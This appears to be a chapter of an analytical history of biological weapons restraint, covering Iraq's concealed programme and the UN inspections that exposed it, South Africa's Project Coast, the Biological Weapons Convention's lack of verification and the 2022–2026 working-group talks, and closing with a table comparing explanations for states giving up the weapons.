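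Russia denies having biological weapons and makes accusations of its own. In October 2026 a Russian diplomat told a UN committee that Moscow was waiting for Washington to answer questions about military biological activity in Ukraine, according to *МИД* (2026), a report by the Russian state broadcaster RT. In an interview for CBRNe World's *The Unravelling of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2026), Leitenberg describes dozens of Russian briefings of this kind as a campaign to bury the facts and weaken the Convention, a practice he traces back to 1949.

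The old secrecy caused another dispute in the same month. A worker at a plague research centre in Siberia died, and the United States warned Russia that withholding the details went against its international health obligations, according to Political Wire's *U.S. Escalates Pressure On Russia Over Siberia Lab Death* (2026). Washington did not allege any weapons work, but after Sverdlovsk, foreign governments have good reason to ask questions when a Russian laboratory discloses little about a death.

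### Why Washington did not rearm

American officials suspected Soviet cheating by 1980 and announced it publicly in 1984, but the United States did not go back to making biological weapons. Its leaders have said little about why, so their reasons have to be inferred mostly from what they did.

The Reagan administration was willing to rearm. It persuaded Congress to pay for new nerve gas weapons and spent more on vaccines and detectors, which the Convention allows. It could have withdrawn from the Convention on three months' notice if it had wanted a biological arsenal badly enough. The arguments Kissinger's staff made in 1969 still applied. A Soviet programme made defences more important, but American biological weapons would still have been slow to take effect.

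Withdrawal would also have hurt the United States diplomatically. American complaints about Sverdlovsk rested on the Convention, and a government that had left it could no longer accuse Moscow of breaking it. Withdrawal would also have given other states an excuse to leave.

By the time Pasechnik provided convincing evidence, the Cold War was ending. Bush and Thatcher wanted Gorbachev to stay in power, so they kept the matter private. After 1991 the United States could send inspectors and pay to convert the factories, which was more promising than building weapons to match those of the Soviet Union, which no longer existed.

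Secrecy may have helped as well. Cross and Carus observe that arms races have usually involved large weapons that rivals can see, such as battleships and bombers. For most of the 1970s and 1980s, Western intelligence badly underestimated the Soviet programme, so Washington never faced the kind of visible, growing threat that leads legislatures to spend more. If Washington had known about the mobilisation plants in 1980, the Joint Chiefs might have revived Wheeler's argument for a biological deterrent, and they might not have lost again.

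## Iraq and South Africa: secret programmes ended by outside pressure and political change

Iraq and South Africa signed the Convention in 1972 and, like the Soviet Union, ran secret offensive programmes afterwards. Iraq gave up its programme after losing a war, while sanctions were ruining its economy and UN inspectors were working in its factories. South Africa closed its programme while the government that had built it was negotiating an end to its own rule. Neither country stopped because its officials had decided, as Nixon's did, that the weapons were not worth keeping.

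### Why Iraq wanted the weapons

Iraq first tried to develop biological weapons in 1974, through an institute that worked in secret for the intelligence service. Investigators found poor results and financial fraud, and the government shut the institute before the end of the decade. The war with Iran, which began in 1980, renewed the government's interest. Iraq's leaders believed that poison gas had halted Iranian offensives, according to the Iraq Survey Group (2004), which the United States set up to search for weapons after it invaded Iraq in 2003. The biological chapter of the group's final report relies heavily on interviews with the scientists.

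One of the scientists, the microbiologist Nassir al-Hindawi, had sent the president's office a research proposal and persuaded Saddam Hussein that disease could help the war effort. By the mid-1980s a small team was at work inside Iraq's main chemical weapons complex. Mahmud Bilal, another senior figure in the programme, told the group that Saddam would have used biological weapons if the war had lasted beyond 1988. Fear of Israel was a second motive, although Bilal admitted that Iraq had no effective way to attack Israel with biological weapons.

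Kissinger's staff had seen no clear military use for American biological weapons. But such weapons looked worth having to Iraq, which had no nuclear weapons, faced an enemy with more soldiers, and had already used one banned weapon without suffering much for it.

In 1990, the year Iraq invaded Kuwait, Hussein Kamel, Saddam's son-in-law and the head of the weapons industries, ordered scientists to produce finished weapons as fast as they could. The United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General on the status of the implementation* (1995) records that Iraq eventually declared making about 30,000 litres of concentrated agent, mostly botulinum toxin and anthrax, and loading more than half of it into 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads. Iraq later lowered the number of bombs to 157, and inspectors could never confirm how much agent it had made.

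In early January 1991 Saddam chose Israeli cities as the first targets, followed by Riyadh and Jeddah in Saudi Arabia, and American forces if they used unconventional weapons. Iraq deployed the weapons but did not use them. Its officials later told the UN that the weapons were a last resort, for retaliation if nuclear weapons hit Baghdad, but also that they were a way to counter a larger army. If the purpose was deterrence, secrecy worked against it, because an enemy has to know about a weapon to be deterred by it. Cross and Carus make a similar point about secret programmes in general.

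### What the inspectors missed

In April 1991 the Security Council's ceasefire terms required Iraq to declare and give up its chemical and biological weapons and its long-range missiles. An oil embargo and other sanctions would stay in place until it did. Tariq Aziz, the foreign minister, replied that Iraq had no biological weapons programme. A new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), sent inspectors to check.

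The war had barely damaged the programme. Coalition aircraft bombed only one of its five main sites, and destroyed a baby milk factory they mistook for another. They missed Al Hakam, the main production plant, because Iraq had built it in the desert without foreign contractors and no outside government knew what it was. Saddam decided to keep it. Before the inspectors arrived, staff cleaned the sites, and in the summer of 1991 Iraq secretly destroyed its biological weapons. Iraq made scientists sign a promise, on pain of death, not to tell the inspectors about production. Al Hakam officially became a plant for pesticide and animal feed.

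UNMOVIC's *Biological Weapons Programme of Iraq* (2005), written by the commission that replaced UNSCOM, describes how much the early inspections missed. When inspectors first visited Al Hakam in September 1991, they noticed the air defences, the bunker-like buildings, the hasty construction and a commercial case that made little sense. But laboratory tests of their samples found nothing, and the plant lacked the safety equipment that they thought anyone handling dangerous germs would need. The Iraqis had accepted the risk of working without it. None of the suspicious sites identified in other governments' intelligence turned out to belong to the programme. That October, UNSCOM's chemical inspectors supervised the destruction of dozens of empty bombs made for biological agents without recognising what they were.

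According to The Trench's *Biological weapon monitoring in Iraq*, Hindawi later told CNN that he had orders to describe Al Hakam as peaceful, but that "the inspectors were not fooled". The inspectors did suspect the plant from the start, but they could not prove anything for almost four years.

Inspections gradually became more intrusive. By 1995 UNSCOM was monitoring 79 biological sites, including universities, breweries and dairies, because ordinary equipment can be used in a weapons programme. It made most of its visits without warning, ran cameras at three sites and had its own aircraft. By the end of that year its operations in Iraq had cost about $100 million, not counting the staff and aircraft that governments lent.

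### The missing growth medium

The breakthrough in uncovering Iraq's programme came from records of its purchases of growth medium, a nutrient in which laboratories grow bacteria. Hospitals use small amounts of it to diagnose infections. According to an April 1995 United Nations report, a government import office bought nearly 39 tonnes in 1988, while all of Iraq's hospitals together used less than 200 kilograms a year. At that rate the purchase would have lasted nearly two centuries, but the manufacturer guaranteed it for only four or five years. It came in drums of 25 to 100 kilograms, although diagnostic laboratories buy packets of a kilogram or less because the medium spoils once opened. The order also left out the types that hospitals use most.

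Inspectors found 22 tonnes of bacterial growth medium still in storage. Iraq said it had sent the other 17 tonnes to provincial hospitals, and that rioters had destroyed all of it after the war, together with the paperwork. By Iraq's account, only regions that had riots had received any. Iraq never resupplied these hospitals, although it had plenty left. Officials produced documents recording the deliveries, then admitted they had "recreated" the documents.

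UNSCOM had outside help in assembling this case. According to JTA, a Jewish news agency citing the *New York Times*, it asked several governments in December 1994 for their records of sales to Iraq, and Israel supplied papers on ten tons of growth medium from a British company. The inspectors also had confirmation from a foreign supplier that Iraq had tried to buy particularly dangerous anthrax strains, though Iraq denied this.

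In May 1995 Aziz told Rolf Ekéus, UNSCOM's chairman, that Iraq would address the biological question in late June if it saw a prospect of sanctions being eased. On 1 July Iraqi officials admitted that they had run an offensive programme and made agents in bulk at Al Hakam. They still denied having put any in weapons.

### Hussein Kamel's defection

Iraq repeated this denial in a formal declaration on 4 August and threatened to stop cooperating at the end of the month unless the Security Council moved towards lifting sanctions. Three days later Hussein Kamel left Baghdad for Jordan. The government, not knowing what he would reveal, dropped the ultimatum and accused him of hiding everything from his colleagues. On 17 August it admitted to the bombs and warheads.

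Three days after that, as Ekéus was leaving for the airfield, an Iraqi minister suggested that he stop at a farm that had belonged to Kamel. In a locked chicken house there, his team found boxes holding more than half a million pages of documents. Most were about nuclear work. Only about 200 items were about the biological programme, a small number given that it had started twenty years earlier.

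UNSCOM used its own inspectors and other countries' sales records to get Iraq to admit, five weeks before the defection, that it had made the agents. It took the defection to make Iraq admit to the weapons as well, and without it Iraq might well have kept to its July account.

### Why the Iraqi programme ended

In 1996 Iraq demolished its Al Hakam factory under UN supervision, which the Iraq Survey Group treats as the practical end of the programme. The weapons had been gone since 1991, but the group judged that Saddam had meant to keep the scientists and the factory and start again once the inspectors left. Iraq enlarged Al Hakam between 1992 and 1994. It gave up the plan in late 1995, when the economy was at its lowest point, because another discovery would have ruined its chances of getting sanctions lifted. The group found no plans for a new military programme after 1996, and no sign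 that biological weapons were discussed at the presidential level. The scientists still had their knowledge, and the group thought Iraq could have restarted on a small scale within weeks or months.

The Iraq Survey Group concluded that Saddam wanted to rebuild his arsenal after sanctions with a different mix of missiles, battlefield chemical weapons and eventually nuclear weapons, mainly because of Iran. The group had to infer much of this from interviews with prisoners, who had their own reasons for what they said. If the group is right, Saddam valued biological weapons least, much as the American Joint Chiefs had in 1969, but he was willing to give them up only after sanctions had made them expensive to keep.

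### Proving that weapons do not exist

UN inspectors left Iraq in December 1998. Their last major report, United Nations (1999), stated the following month that nobody could account for what Iraq had made and destroyed, because its biological declaration could not be trusted. When UNMOVIC's inspectors entered Iraq at the end of 2002, the American and British governments were convinced that it had kept or rebuilt its arsenal. In February 2003 Colin Powell, the American Secretary of State, told the Security Council that Iraq was making biological agents in mobile factories.

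That claim rested mainly on one man, a chemical engineer who said Iraq had built seven mobile units and that three had begun production. *ISG Investigation of Iraq's Reported Mobile Biological Warfare Agent Production Capability* (2004), an annex to the Iraq Survey Group's report, calls his reliability "highly questionable". The group found no such units and concluded that two captured trailers had almost certainly been built to make hydrogen. In October 2004 the group's head, Charles Duelfer, told the Senate that Iraq had destroyed its chemical and biological stockpiles after the 1991 war, as Kerr reports in *Duelfer Disproves U.S. WMD Claims*.

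Iraq had destroyed its biological weapons in secret, kept no usable records and then lied about the programme for four years, so its true statement that the weapons were gone was very hard to verify and sounded like another lie. Iraq began digging up the destruction site again in February 2003, and by the time the inspectors had to leave that March, they had verified the remains of 128 of the 157 bombs. They could not account for every sample of bacteria, and a single vial is enough to grow more. Even the Iraq Survey Group, working in an occupied country, could not document that the destruction was complete. It also found that one official had kept some cultures until 2003, and that the intelligence service had run laboratories that the UN never knew about.

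None of this amounted to an arsenal. Governments had treated gaps in Iraq's accounts as evidence of weapons, probably in part because Iraq had deceived them before. UNMOVIC's inspectors had found no evidence of renewed biological weapons work, and their finding proved correct.

### Project Coast

South Africa's programme was aimed at a different enemy. P. W. Botha, who became the country's leader in 1978, thought that white minority rule faced an all-out assault and needed a "total strategy" in response. NTI's *South Africa Chemical Overview* traces the programme to that policy. The military set up the programme in 1981 under the codename Project Coast, led by an army doctor, Wouter Basson. South Africa was already a full party to the Convention.

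Gould and Folb (2002), in *Project Coast*, conclude that the main motive for South Africa's programme was to deal with political opponents at home. Front companies did the work, with Roodeplaat Research Laboratories handling the biological side. Apart from a tear gas, Gould and Folb found no sign that the project produced any agent on a large scale for weapons. It made small quantities, mostly for assassinations. Members of the security forces used some of these agents in murders and attempted murders, and the book's preface mentions at least one attempt to infect a whole community.

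Cross and Carus group South Africa with several states whose security services ran programmes against dissidents and guerrillas. They also list Basson among the scientists who pressed for such programmes. Kissinger's sense of military utility hardly applies here, because slow, deniable weapons are useful for assassination.

South Africa's Truth and Reconciliation Commission (TRC), which investigated the abuses of the apartheid years, called the programme's science "pedestrian, misdirected, ineffectual and unproductive". The TRC's *Special Investigation into Project Coast* adds that the programme cost tens and perhaps hundreds of millions of rands, and that several of the people involved made themselves rich.

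### How Project Coast closed and came to light

*South Africa's chemical and biological warfare programme* (Gould, 2005) dates the end of the programme, known as Project Coast, to 1993, while Gould's earlier book with Folb gives 1995 as the official date. Either way, the programme ended around the same time as apartheid. President F. W. de Klerk had legalised the African National Congress in 1990 and was negotiating with it, so the people Project Coast had treated as the enemy were about to form the government.

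Gould finds that the United States knew of South Africa's programme but pressed for its closure only in 1993, shortly before the first democratic election. The United States and Britain formally protested to de Klerk in April 1994, the month of the vote. The timing suggests that the two governments worried less about what the old regime was doing with the programme than about who might acquire its knowledge next. Their protests may have hastened the closure or made it more thorough, but by then the programme had lost its purpose.

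De Klerk announced in 1993 that South Africa had built and dismantled nuclear weapons, but the biological work stayed secret. In 1996 the surgeon general and an intelligence official told the Commission that the programme had been purely defensive and no longer existed. In January 1997 the police arrested Basson on suspicion of dealing in the drug Ecstasy, and investigators found four trunks of Project Coast documents at the home of an associate. The Commission also had two amnesty applications from participants.

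Two weeks before the hearings, Nelson Mandela's government asked the Commission to hold them behind closed doors, fearing that public hearings would spread dangerous knowledge and embarrass countries that might have helped the programme. The Commission refused, but let a government lawyer attend to stop any risky disclosure. Scientists and managers testified in public in June and July 1998. Basson's criminal trial began the next year, and in April 2002 the judge acquitted him of every charge.

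### Pressure and evidence

Laboratory evidence played almost no part in exposing either programme. The inspectors' early samples from Al Hakam misled them, and Iraq's programme was exposed by invoices, forged delivery notes and admissions by a frightened government. In South Africa the evidence came from a drugs arrest, trunks of documents and people seeking amnesty. Based on the Iraqi case, UNMOVIC advised future inspectors to rely on interviews and on financial and procurement records as well as samples.

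Iraq is the best case for intrusive inspection, since UNMOVIC could say that the country "could not completely hide" its programme. But the inspectors needed four years, even though they could go almost anywhere and had the backing of an oil embargo. Iraq accepted these terms only because it had lost a war. The embargo was also part of the reason Iraq hid the programme, since admitting to it might prolong sanctions. Iraq confessed when it thought that doing so might end them.

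No inspectors worked in South Africa, and the Convention it had joined provided none. A change of government did more to open the records than any treaty had. The new leaders later used the country's history of disclosure to take a leading part in talks on strengthening the Convention, where the main dispute was over inspections.

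## Why the biological weapons treaty has no inspections

In the 1990s, South Africa's new government joined talks to add the inspections that the Convention's negotiators had left out in 1971. At that time the Soviet Union would not admit foreign inspectors, and the United States, which had already given up its own weapons, saw little need to insist. Both positions later changed, and Moscow let British and American teams into some of its institutes. Inspectors now visit chemical plants around the world under the 1993 treaty, but the Convention still has no inspections.

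### Moscow accepts a separate treaty

In September 1969, two months after Britain tabled its draft, the Soviet Union and its allies proposed a rival treaty covering chemical and biological weapons together. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological*, an official history of the negotiation, the Soviet delegate argued that the Geneva Protocol had covered both, and that banning only biological weapons might intensify the chemical arms race. The Americans sided with Britain, arguing that many states would not give up chemical weapons without reliable assurance that others had done the same. Talks continued through 1970 without result.

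On 30 March 1971 the Soviet Union and its allies dropped their objection and submitted a draft limited to biological weapons and toxins. *Germ warfare pact nearer* (1971), a report that August in the New Zealand newspaper The Press, described this as a "sudden change in policy" after two years of criticising the British draft. The reasons for the change are uncertain. The Soviet decision to expand its own programme probably does not explain it, because Leitenberg dates that decision to the end of the year, some nine months later. A simpler explanation is that the new draft required very little of Moscow, since it did not restrict Soviet chemical weapons or require foreign inspections.

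The *Draft Convention Submitted to the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament* (1971), published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, required the parties to consult one another about problems and allowed them to complain to the UN Security Council, but it had no provision for inspectors. Moscow had refused on-site inspection in other arms talks, treating it as a licence for spying. The 1963 treaty banning most nuclear tests left out underground ones largely because the two sides could not agree on inspections.

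The United States did not object to the lack of inspections. Within weeks of the Soviet offer, Nixon approved "moving ahead promptly", according to Kissinger's *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs*. On 5 August the two governments submitted separate but identical texts, and in December the General Assembly endorsed the treaty by 110 votes to none. France abstained, partly because it thought the controls inadequate. China, which had taken no part in the talks, later called the treaty a "sham" and criticised it for leaving out chemical weapons.

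### What checks were worth to Washington

In 1969 American officials worried that an unverifiable treaty on biological weapons would set a bad precedent for other agreements. By 1971 the decision was easier, because the United States had already given up its own and the treaty required almost nothing more of it. Soviet compliance would be a gain, and Soviet cheating would leave the United States roughly where it would have been without a treaty, except that it might wrongly believe the problem was solved. Proof of cheating would not have changed American plans much, because the government relied on nuclear weapons for deterrence and meant to continue its defensive research regardless.

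The United States took a different position on gas. Its armed services wanted to keep gas, and the government demanded reliable assurance before it would disarm. States seem to have demanded more verification for weapons they valued more. France was an exception, since it also had nuclear weapons and little interest in biological weapons but refused to sign the treaty without controls.

The US Senate does not seem to have minded the lack of inspections. Its Foreign Relations Committee delayed the Convention for about two years, but the dispute was about whether the Geneva Protocol covered tear gas and herbicides. The full Senate approved the Convention unanimously in December 1974.

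### Complaints to the Security Council

Under Article VI of the Convention, a party that finds another in breach may complain to the Security Council. The complaint should include "all possible evidence", and every party promises to cooperate with any investigation the Council starts.

This procedure is flawed because any of the Council's five permanent members can veto an investigation. Those members are the United States, Russia (formerly the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China, and they include all three governments that keep the treaty's official copies. The Soviet Union, for example, could have blocked any inquiry into Sverdlovsk. A smaller state has no veto but may have an ally with one. The evidence requirement makes things worse, because a government usually cannot get good evidence without an investigation.

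Britain's 1969 draft would have let a state under biological attack go to the UN Secretary-General, avoiding a Security Council veto. The final text dropped this provision. The UN later gave the Secretary-General a separate mechanism for investigating alleged use, but it does not cover secret laboratories or stockpiles.

No party used Article VI until 2022, when Russia asked the Council to investigate laboratories in Ukraine that the United States had supported. Only Russia and China voted for the proposal. The United States, Britain and France voted against it and the other ten members abstained, so it would have failed even without a veto. A complaint from a government that many others distrust gets nowhere under this procedure, whether or not it has merit. (Most governments thought this one had none.)

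### Why biology is hard to inspect

Nuclear inspectors work largely by measuring how much uranium or plutonium enters a plant and how much leaves, and a shortfall is evidence of diversion. Chemical inspectors can do something similar with the ingredients of nerve gas. But bacteria multiply, so a laboratory that lawfully holds a small sample can grow a large quantity from it whenever the government wants one. Measuring what a laboratory holds therefore shows very little about what the state could have in a few weeks, and destroying a stockpile proves little for the same reason. *Back to the Future for Verification in the Biological Disarmament Regime?* (Revill, Borrie and Lennane, 2022), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, quotes the arms control scholar Filippa Lentzos's conclusion that biology "defies material accountancy-type verification".

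Equipment is hard for inspectors to judge because vaccine makers, drug companies, brewers and weapons programmes all need vessels for growing microbes. James Lewis, writing for CEPA, the Center for European Policy Analysis, notes that early arms control efforts even considered restrictions on breweries. Some factories now use disposable vessels and can switch quickly from one product to another, so an inspector who finds nothing suspicious learns little about what the factory will be making a few months later.

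The Convention separates legal from illegal work by its purpose. Article I bans agents "of types and in quantities" that have no peaceful justification, so a vial of anthrax is legal in a vaccine laboratory and illegal in a weapons laboratory. Some defensive work is hard to tell from offensive work, even from inside the laboratory, because testing a vaccine or a detector requires the disease. NTI's *The INTENT Framework* (2025) defends this definition because it can cover technologies that nobody foresaw in 1972, but also traces the treaty's weakness to the difficulty of proving malicious intent. Both points seem right to the extent that a list of banned equipment would be easier to check but would by now be badly out of date.

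To judge the purpose of a laboratory's work, an inspector has to see its records, samples and experiments, and the people who do them. That access can expose secrets. A drug company's strains and production methods may be very valuable to a competitor, and a military laboratory's vaccine research can reveal which diseases its country cannot yet protect soldiers against. As inspectors see more, inspections become more useful but also, to about the same degree, more objectionable.

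These difficulties don't make verification impossible. UN inspectors in Iraq eventually uncovered a programme from purchase records that made no sense, but they had powers that no undefeated country would accept. Revill and colleagues settle for a definition of verification that includes "an increased level of assurance" that states are complying. Much of the later argument was about whether that modest goal was worth the burden.

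### Ten years of drafting

The end of the Cold War and the discovery of how little anyone had known about Iraq's weapons programs revived interest in verification. At their review conference in September 1991, the Convention's parties set up a group of government experts, called VEREX, to study possible verification measures from a purely technical standpoint. By September 1993 it had evaluated 21 measures. Some, such as monitoring scientific journals, trade figures and satellite images, needed no access to sites, while others required entering buildings.

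The experts concluded that these measures, used together, would strengthen the Convention. They acknowledged that some of the technology was immature, and they did not promise that inspectors would catch every violation. Revill and colleagues report that the best commercial satellites of the day could not distinguish objects smaller than about five to ten metres across, so they were not much help in finding a laboratory.

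A special conference in 1994 then created the Ad Hoc Group to draft a legally binding agreement, usually called the protocol. Its cautiously worded mandate, which Dando and Whitby (2025) reprint, was to consider "appropriate measures, including possible verification measures". The group's work went well beyond inspections, and each part gave some states a reason to delay the others. It had to define terms, improve the voluntary exchange of information that the parties had begun in the 1980s, and work out how states would share biology for peaceful purposes, as Article X of the Convention requires.

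The group met for 24 sessions between 1995 and 2001. From 1997 it worked on a single draft in which square brackets marked disputed wording. Revill and colleagues counted more than 1,200 pairs of brackets in the last version. The chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, tried to break the deadlock with his own compromise text, but seven governments, including China, Iran and Pakistan, wanted to go back to negotiating the bracketed draft.

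### The American rejection of July 2001

On 25 July 2001 the American delegate, Donald Mahley, told the group that the United States could not accept the compromise because it would be ineffective, and the negotiations collapsed. The United States also feared exposing its biodefence work, and American drug and biotechnology companies feared that inspectors would take their trade secrets.

The complaint about effectiveness was plausible. A government could hide weapons work at an undeclared site, and a short visit to a declared one might find nothing, as the first visit to Al Hakam had shown. Supporters of a protocol could cite the VEREX finding that several weak measures together are better than any one of them. Other governments can also check a false declaration against their own intelligence, and Iraq's false declarations eventually helped to expose its weapons work. The alternative to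 Tóth's text in 2001 was to have no checks.

The obvious reply to concerns about secrecy was that the chemical industry had accepted inspections a few years earlier. Nikita Smidovich, a former UN weapons inspector, thinks the comparison fails because of the industries' histories, not their technology. In an interview that Revill and colleagues quote, he says chemical companies felt some "historical guilt" about their part in chemical weapons, while biotechnology companies had no such history and never accepted routine inspection.

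An inspection system can be both too weak and too intrusive. Honest states with large drug industries and defence laboratories would have borne most of the intrusion, while a determined cheat might still have escaped detection. The United States had more of both than any other state. In 1971 it could accept a treaty without verification because it had little to lose from one, but by 2001 it had a good deal to lose from verification itself.

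Other Western governments expressed disappointment, and some members of the Non-Aligned Movement, the large bloc of mostly developing countries, were much harsher. They had reason to be annoyed, but the United States was not solely responsible for the collapse. *Back to the Future*, two of whose three authors took part in the talks, reports that the group was still some way from agreeing on a robust system when the talks collapsed. Other major powers shared some of the American worries, and most Western governments had already replaced the word "verification" with "enhancing confidence". The paper also doubts that the 2001 text would have improved confidence much in the years since.

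### The working group created in 2022

For two decades after the collapse, the parties barely discussed verification. They did create a secretariat, which had a staff of three in 2022. At the review conference that year, accusations that some states were doing weapons-related research prevented the usual article-by-article review, according to a brief from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy. The conference still agreed to set up a working group on strengthening the Convention, with verification as one of its seven topics.

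When the group took up verification in December 2023, the discussion was more constructive than many expected. Revill (2024) reports in *How the Biological Weapons Convention could verify treaty compliance* that delegates moved past the old dispute over the protocol and recognised tools that had not existed in the 1990s, such as openly available data and forensic analysis of microbes, which can help trace a sample's origin. He also sees a persistent gap between what is technically possible and what governments will accept. Dando and Whitby think the treaty is unlikely to be strengthened quickly, but that when the chance comes, the changes will probably have to include declarations, visits and inspections like those for chemical weapons.

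The group decides by consensus, so any party to the Convention can block an agreement. It failed to adopt a final report in December 2025. Guthrie (2025), who writes daily accounts of the meetings, thought the decision to continue into 2026 had removed the pressure for quick results.

The BWC Working Group held its next-to-last session in Geneva from 17 to 21 August 2026, chaired by Frederico Meyer, a Brazilian ambassador. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) describes a draft that showed text agreed in formal session in green and text agreed only in private consultations in yellow. On the first day, several delegations refused to agree formally to text they had accepted in private, and Meyer ended the meeting early so that delegations could consider whether they wanted to be serious. The talks went better after that, and by the end of the session 93.5 per cent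 of the draft was green or yellow.

That figure is less encouraging than it sounds, because no paragraph counts unless governments accept the whole report. The unfinished part included some of the oldest disputes. Countries that import biological equipment want to be able to challenge refused sales, while exporting countries want to keep the right to refuse. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes these transfer controls as deeply contested. Russia and Iran had raised objections in recent sessions, and a week before the August meeting their ministers agreed to cooperate more closely on the Convention.

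The delegations were negotiating over which verification topics a further working group could discuss. American delegates questioned the phrase "legally-binding", and India wanted any arrangement to apply equally to every party. By the last day, the delegations had agreed on most of the topics, using language from Article I. Even if the negotiations succeeded completely, they would therefore lead only to more talks about verification, though with an agreed agenda, which the Convention has not had since 2001.

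Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that without agreement in December "the whole process risks imploding". According to CBW Events, some delegates were already wondering whether a different forum might work better, and Guthrie thought the Geneva Protocol would be the obvious choice. Using the Protocol would avoid the quarrel over trade, but it bans only use, so secret production would still go unchecked.

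The final session opened on 7 December 2026 without agreement on the report and was due to end on the 11th. In a video message, UN Secretary-General António Guterres reminded delegates that the Convention provides no way to verify compliance, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026). Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat* reports that he also asked them to reach consensus that week. If they do, the report goes to the 2027 review conference. Meyer has suggested that the conference put some decisions into effect at once, because the next is not until 2032.

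### Verification by AI

President Trump took a different approach in September 2025, when he told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an international effort to enforce the Convention with an AI verification system that everyone could trust. According to SIPRI, American diplomats invited other countries to join the initiative the following month at the First Committee, the Assembly's disarmament forum.

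AI could plausibly help with the measures VEREX studied that need no access to buildings. Software can read far more scientific papers, customs records and company accounts than any team of analysts, and hundreds of commercial satellites now photograph the ground. A program comparing trade data with medical need should flag a mismatch like Iraq's purchase of far more growth medium than its hospitals could use.

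But purchase records would only start an inquiry. Iraq had an explanation for its purchases, and inspectors had to enter the country to show that it was false. Lewis argues more generally that remote verification is difficult without the state's consent. A well-run programme inside a genuine defence laboratory might also buy nothing unusual.

Russia and China would also have little reason to believe an accusation from a US-built system, particularly if the United States would not disclose the data behind it. Other governments remember that the United States wrongly accused Iraq of having mobile biological weapons factories. Giordano (2025), in *Biotechnologies and the Treaty Gap*, calls the plan promising but warns that a hostile state could adapt the same algorithms to evade the monitoring or to subvert the AI that does it.

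There has been little visible progress. Guthrie's daily reports from the August 2026 session mention no American proposal for AI verification. At home, the administration was by then reviving biosecurity work it had earlier cut, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration strengthens biosecurity against potential AI threats*. A year after the speech, NTI's *Trump-Xi Summit* still described a "leadership vacuum" on AI and biological weapons.

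Revill and colleagues argued in 2022 that even the best verification technology is of little use without an accepted procedure for invoking it. If an AI system identified a suspicious factory, the government that ran the system could ask the owner for an explanation or take the matter to the Security Council, as it could have in 1975.

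## Which explanation fits the biological weapons cases

A government that started a secret biological weapons programme today would run little risk of an inspector finding it, yet few governments seem to want one. In its April 2025 compliance report, the US government accused only Russia and North Korea of having offensive programmes, though it also raised concerns about Iran and China. Cross and Carus note that even four programmes would be a historically low number. Some programmes may have escaped notice, as much of the Soviet one did, but the lack of inspections has evidently not led many governments to rearm. Most must have reasons other than the risk of inspection for not building these weapons.

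### The cases side by side

The table scores how well each of the four explanations accounts for what a government did. "Strong" means that evidence from the time shows that the cause influenced the decision. "Some" means that it probably made a difference, and "weak" that it explains little. "Against" means that the government did the opposite of what the explanation predicts. Scientists' advocacy counts in either direction, since scientists lobbied for these weapons as well as against them. The scores are judgements, and a careful reader could score several one step higher or lower. France and Canada are left out because the evidence on how their programmes ended is too thin.

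| Case | Stigma | Scientists' advocacy | Low military utility | Strategic calculation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain lets its offensive work lapse, 1950s | Weak: the public hardly knew of it | Against: its own scientists defended the work | Strong: the atomic bomb did the same job better, and nobody fought for the biological one | Weak: worry about other states' weapons appears in the record only in the 1960s |
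| United States renounces biological weapons, 1969 | Some: scandals over gas forced a review | Some: advisers gave officials a case for overruling the generals | Strong: the Joint Chiefs gave way in one meeting | Weak: Kissinger left poorer countries out of his paper for Nixon |
| United States gives up toxins, 1970 | Strong: officials expected the public to see toxins as germs | Some: Meselson made the fullest case, but Kissinger still advised otherwise | Some: the ban cost little, but so did the milder option | Some: the State Department wanted to protect the treaty talks |
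| United States keeps its gas, 1969 | Against: the scandals were about gas | Against: Meselson wanted restraint on gas too | Strong: the services valued gas and kept it | Weak: fear of gas in poorer countries' hands did not change the policy |
| Soviet Union expands its programme, 1971 | Against: it signed the ban and hid the weapons | Strong: Ovchinnikov lobbied for the expansion | Against: a nuclear power with no known plan for the weapons built more | Against: it had nuclear weapons to protect and cheated anyway |
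| Iraq abandons its programme, 1995–96 | Weak: Iraq had used gas at little cost | Weak: a scientist helped to start the work, and none is known to have stopped it | Some: Saddam seems to have valued these weapons least | Strong: another discovery would have prolonged sanctions |
| South Africa closes Project Coast, about 1993 | Weak: the public learned of it later | Weak: Basson pushed the programme, and no inside critic is known | Some: the enemy it targeted was about to govern | Some: Britain and the United States pressed for closure |

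Counting up the columns would be misleading because three of the seven rows describe one administration's decisions over about three months, and Nixon gave up toxins partly to protect the renunciation he had already announced. Low utility fits the unforced renunciations best and the Soviet expansion worst. Iraq is the best case for strategic calculation, but Saddam was calculating about sanctions. None of the papers shows a leader giving up the weapons mainly to keep them from poorer countries, which is what scholars usually mean by the strategic argument. Scientists seem to have had more success in getting programmes started than in getting them stopped.

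### The dispute over the taboo

Cross and Carus rank low utility above norms partly because the number of programmes has not risen in recent years, even though the norms against the weapons have arguably come under more challenge. If norms had been the main restraint, some states should have started programmes by now.

This is a better argument than the one from non-use, but it depends on the norms having weakened. Bentley argues that COVID-19 strengthened the taboo by showing people what an attack with disease might look like, so she would expect to see few programmes. Cross and Carus also cite the pandemic, but as a reason for governments to conclude that contagious weapons are useless. Both sides can use the same event as support because nobody has a good way to measure a taboo.

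Neither explanation fits the earlier trend very well. Seven states pursued programmes between the world wars, and by the late 1970s ten offensive programmes were running at once. This happened even though the Geneva Protocol had condemned the weapons throughout that period and their basic drawbacks remained.

In her chapter for Paxton and Yassif's collection, Bentley divides a taboo into disgust, stigma and "fetishization", her term for treating something as an exceptional danger that deserves priority over others. Some analysts think biological weapons are potent and easy to get. Bentley argues that if they are right, or even if the question is open, uselessness can't explain why states have not used the weapons, so there must be another reason, which she thinks is the taboo.

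The argument by elimination fails because officials act on what they believe about a weapon, whether or not analysts later agree. Tucker's evidence from the field trials does not change what Kissinger's staff believed when they advised Nixon. Bentley also mainly explains why states do not use the weapons, while Cross and Carus mostly explain why states do not build them. Britain ran its programme while it was a party to the Geneva Protocol, so the taboo of those years evidently did not cover owning the weapons.

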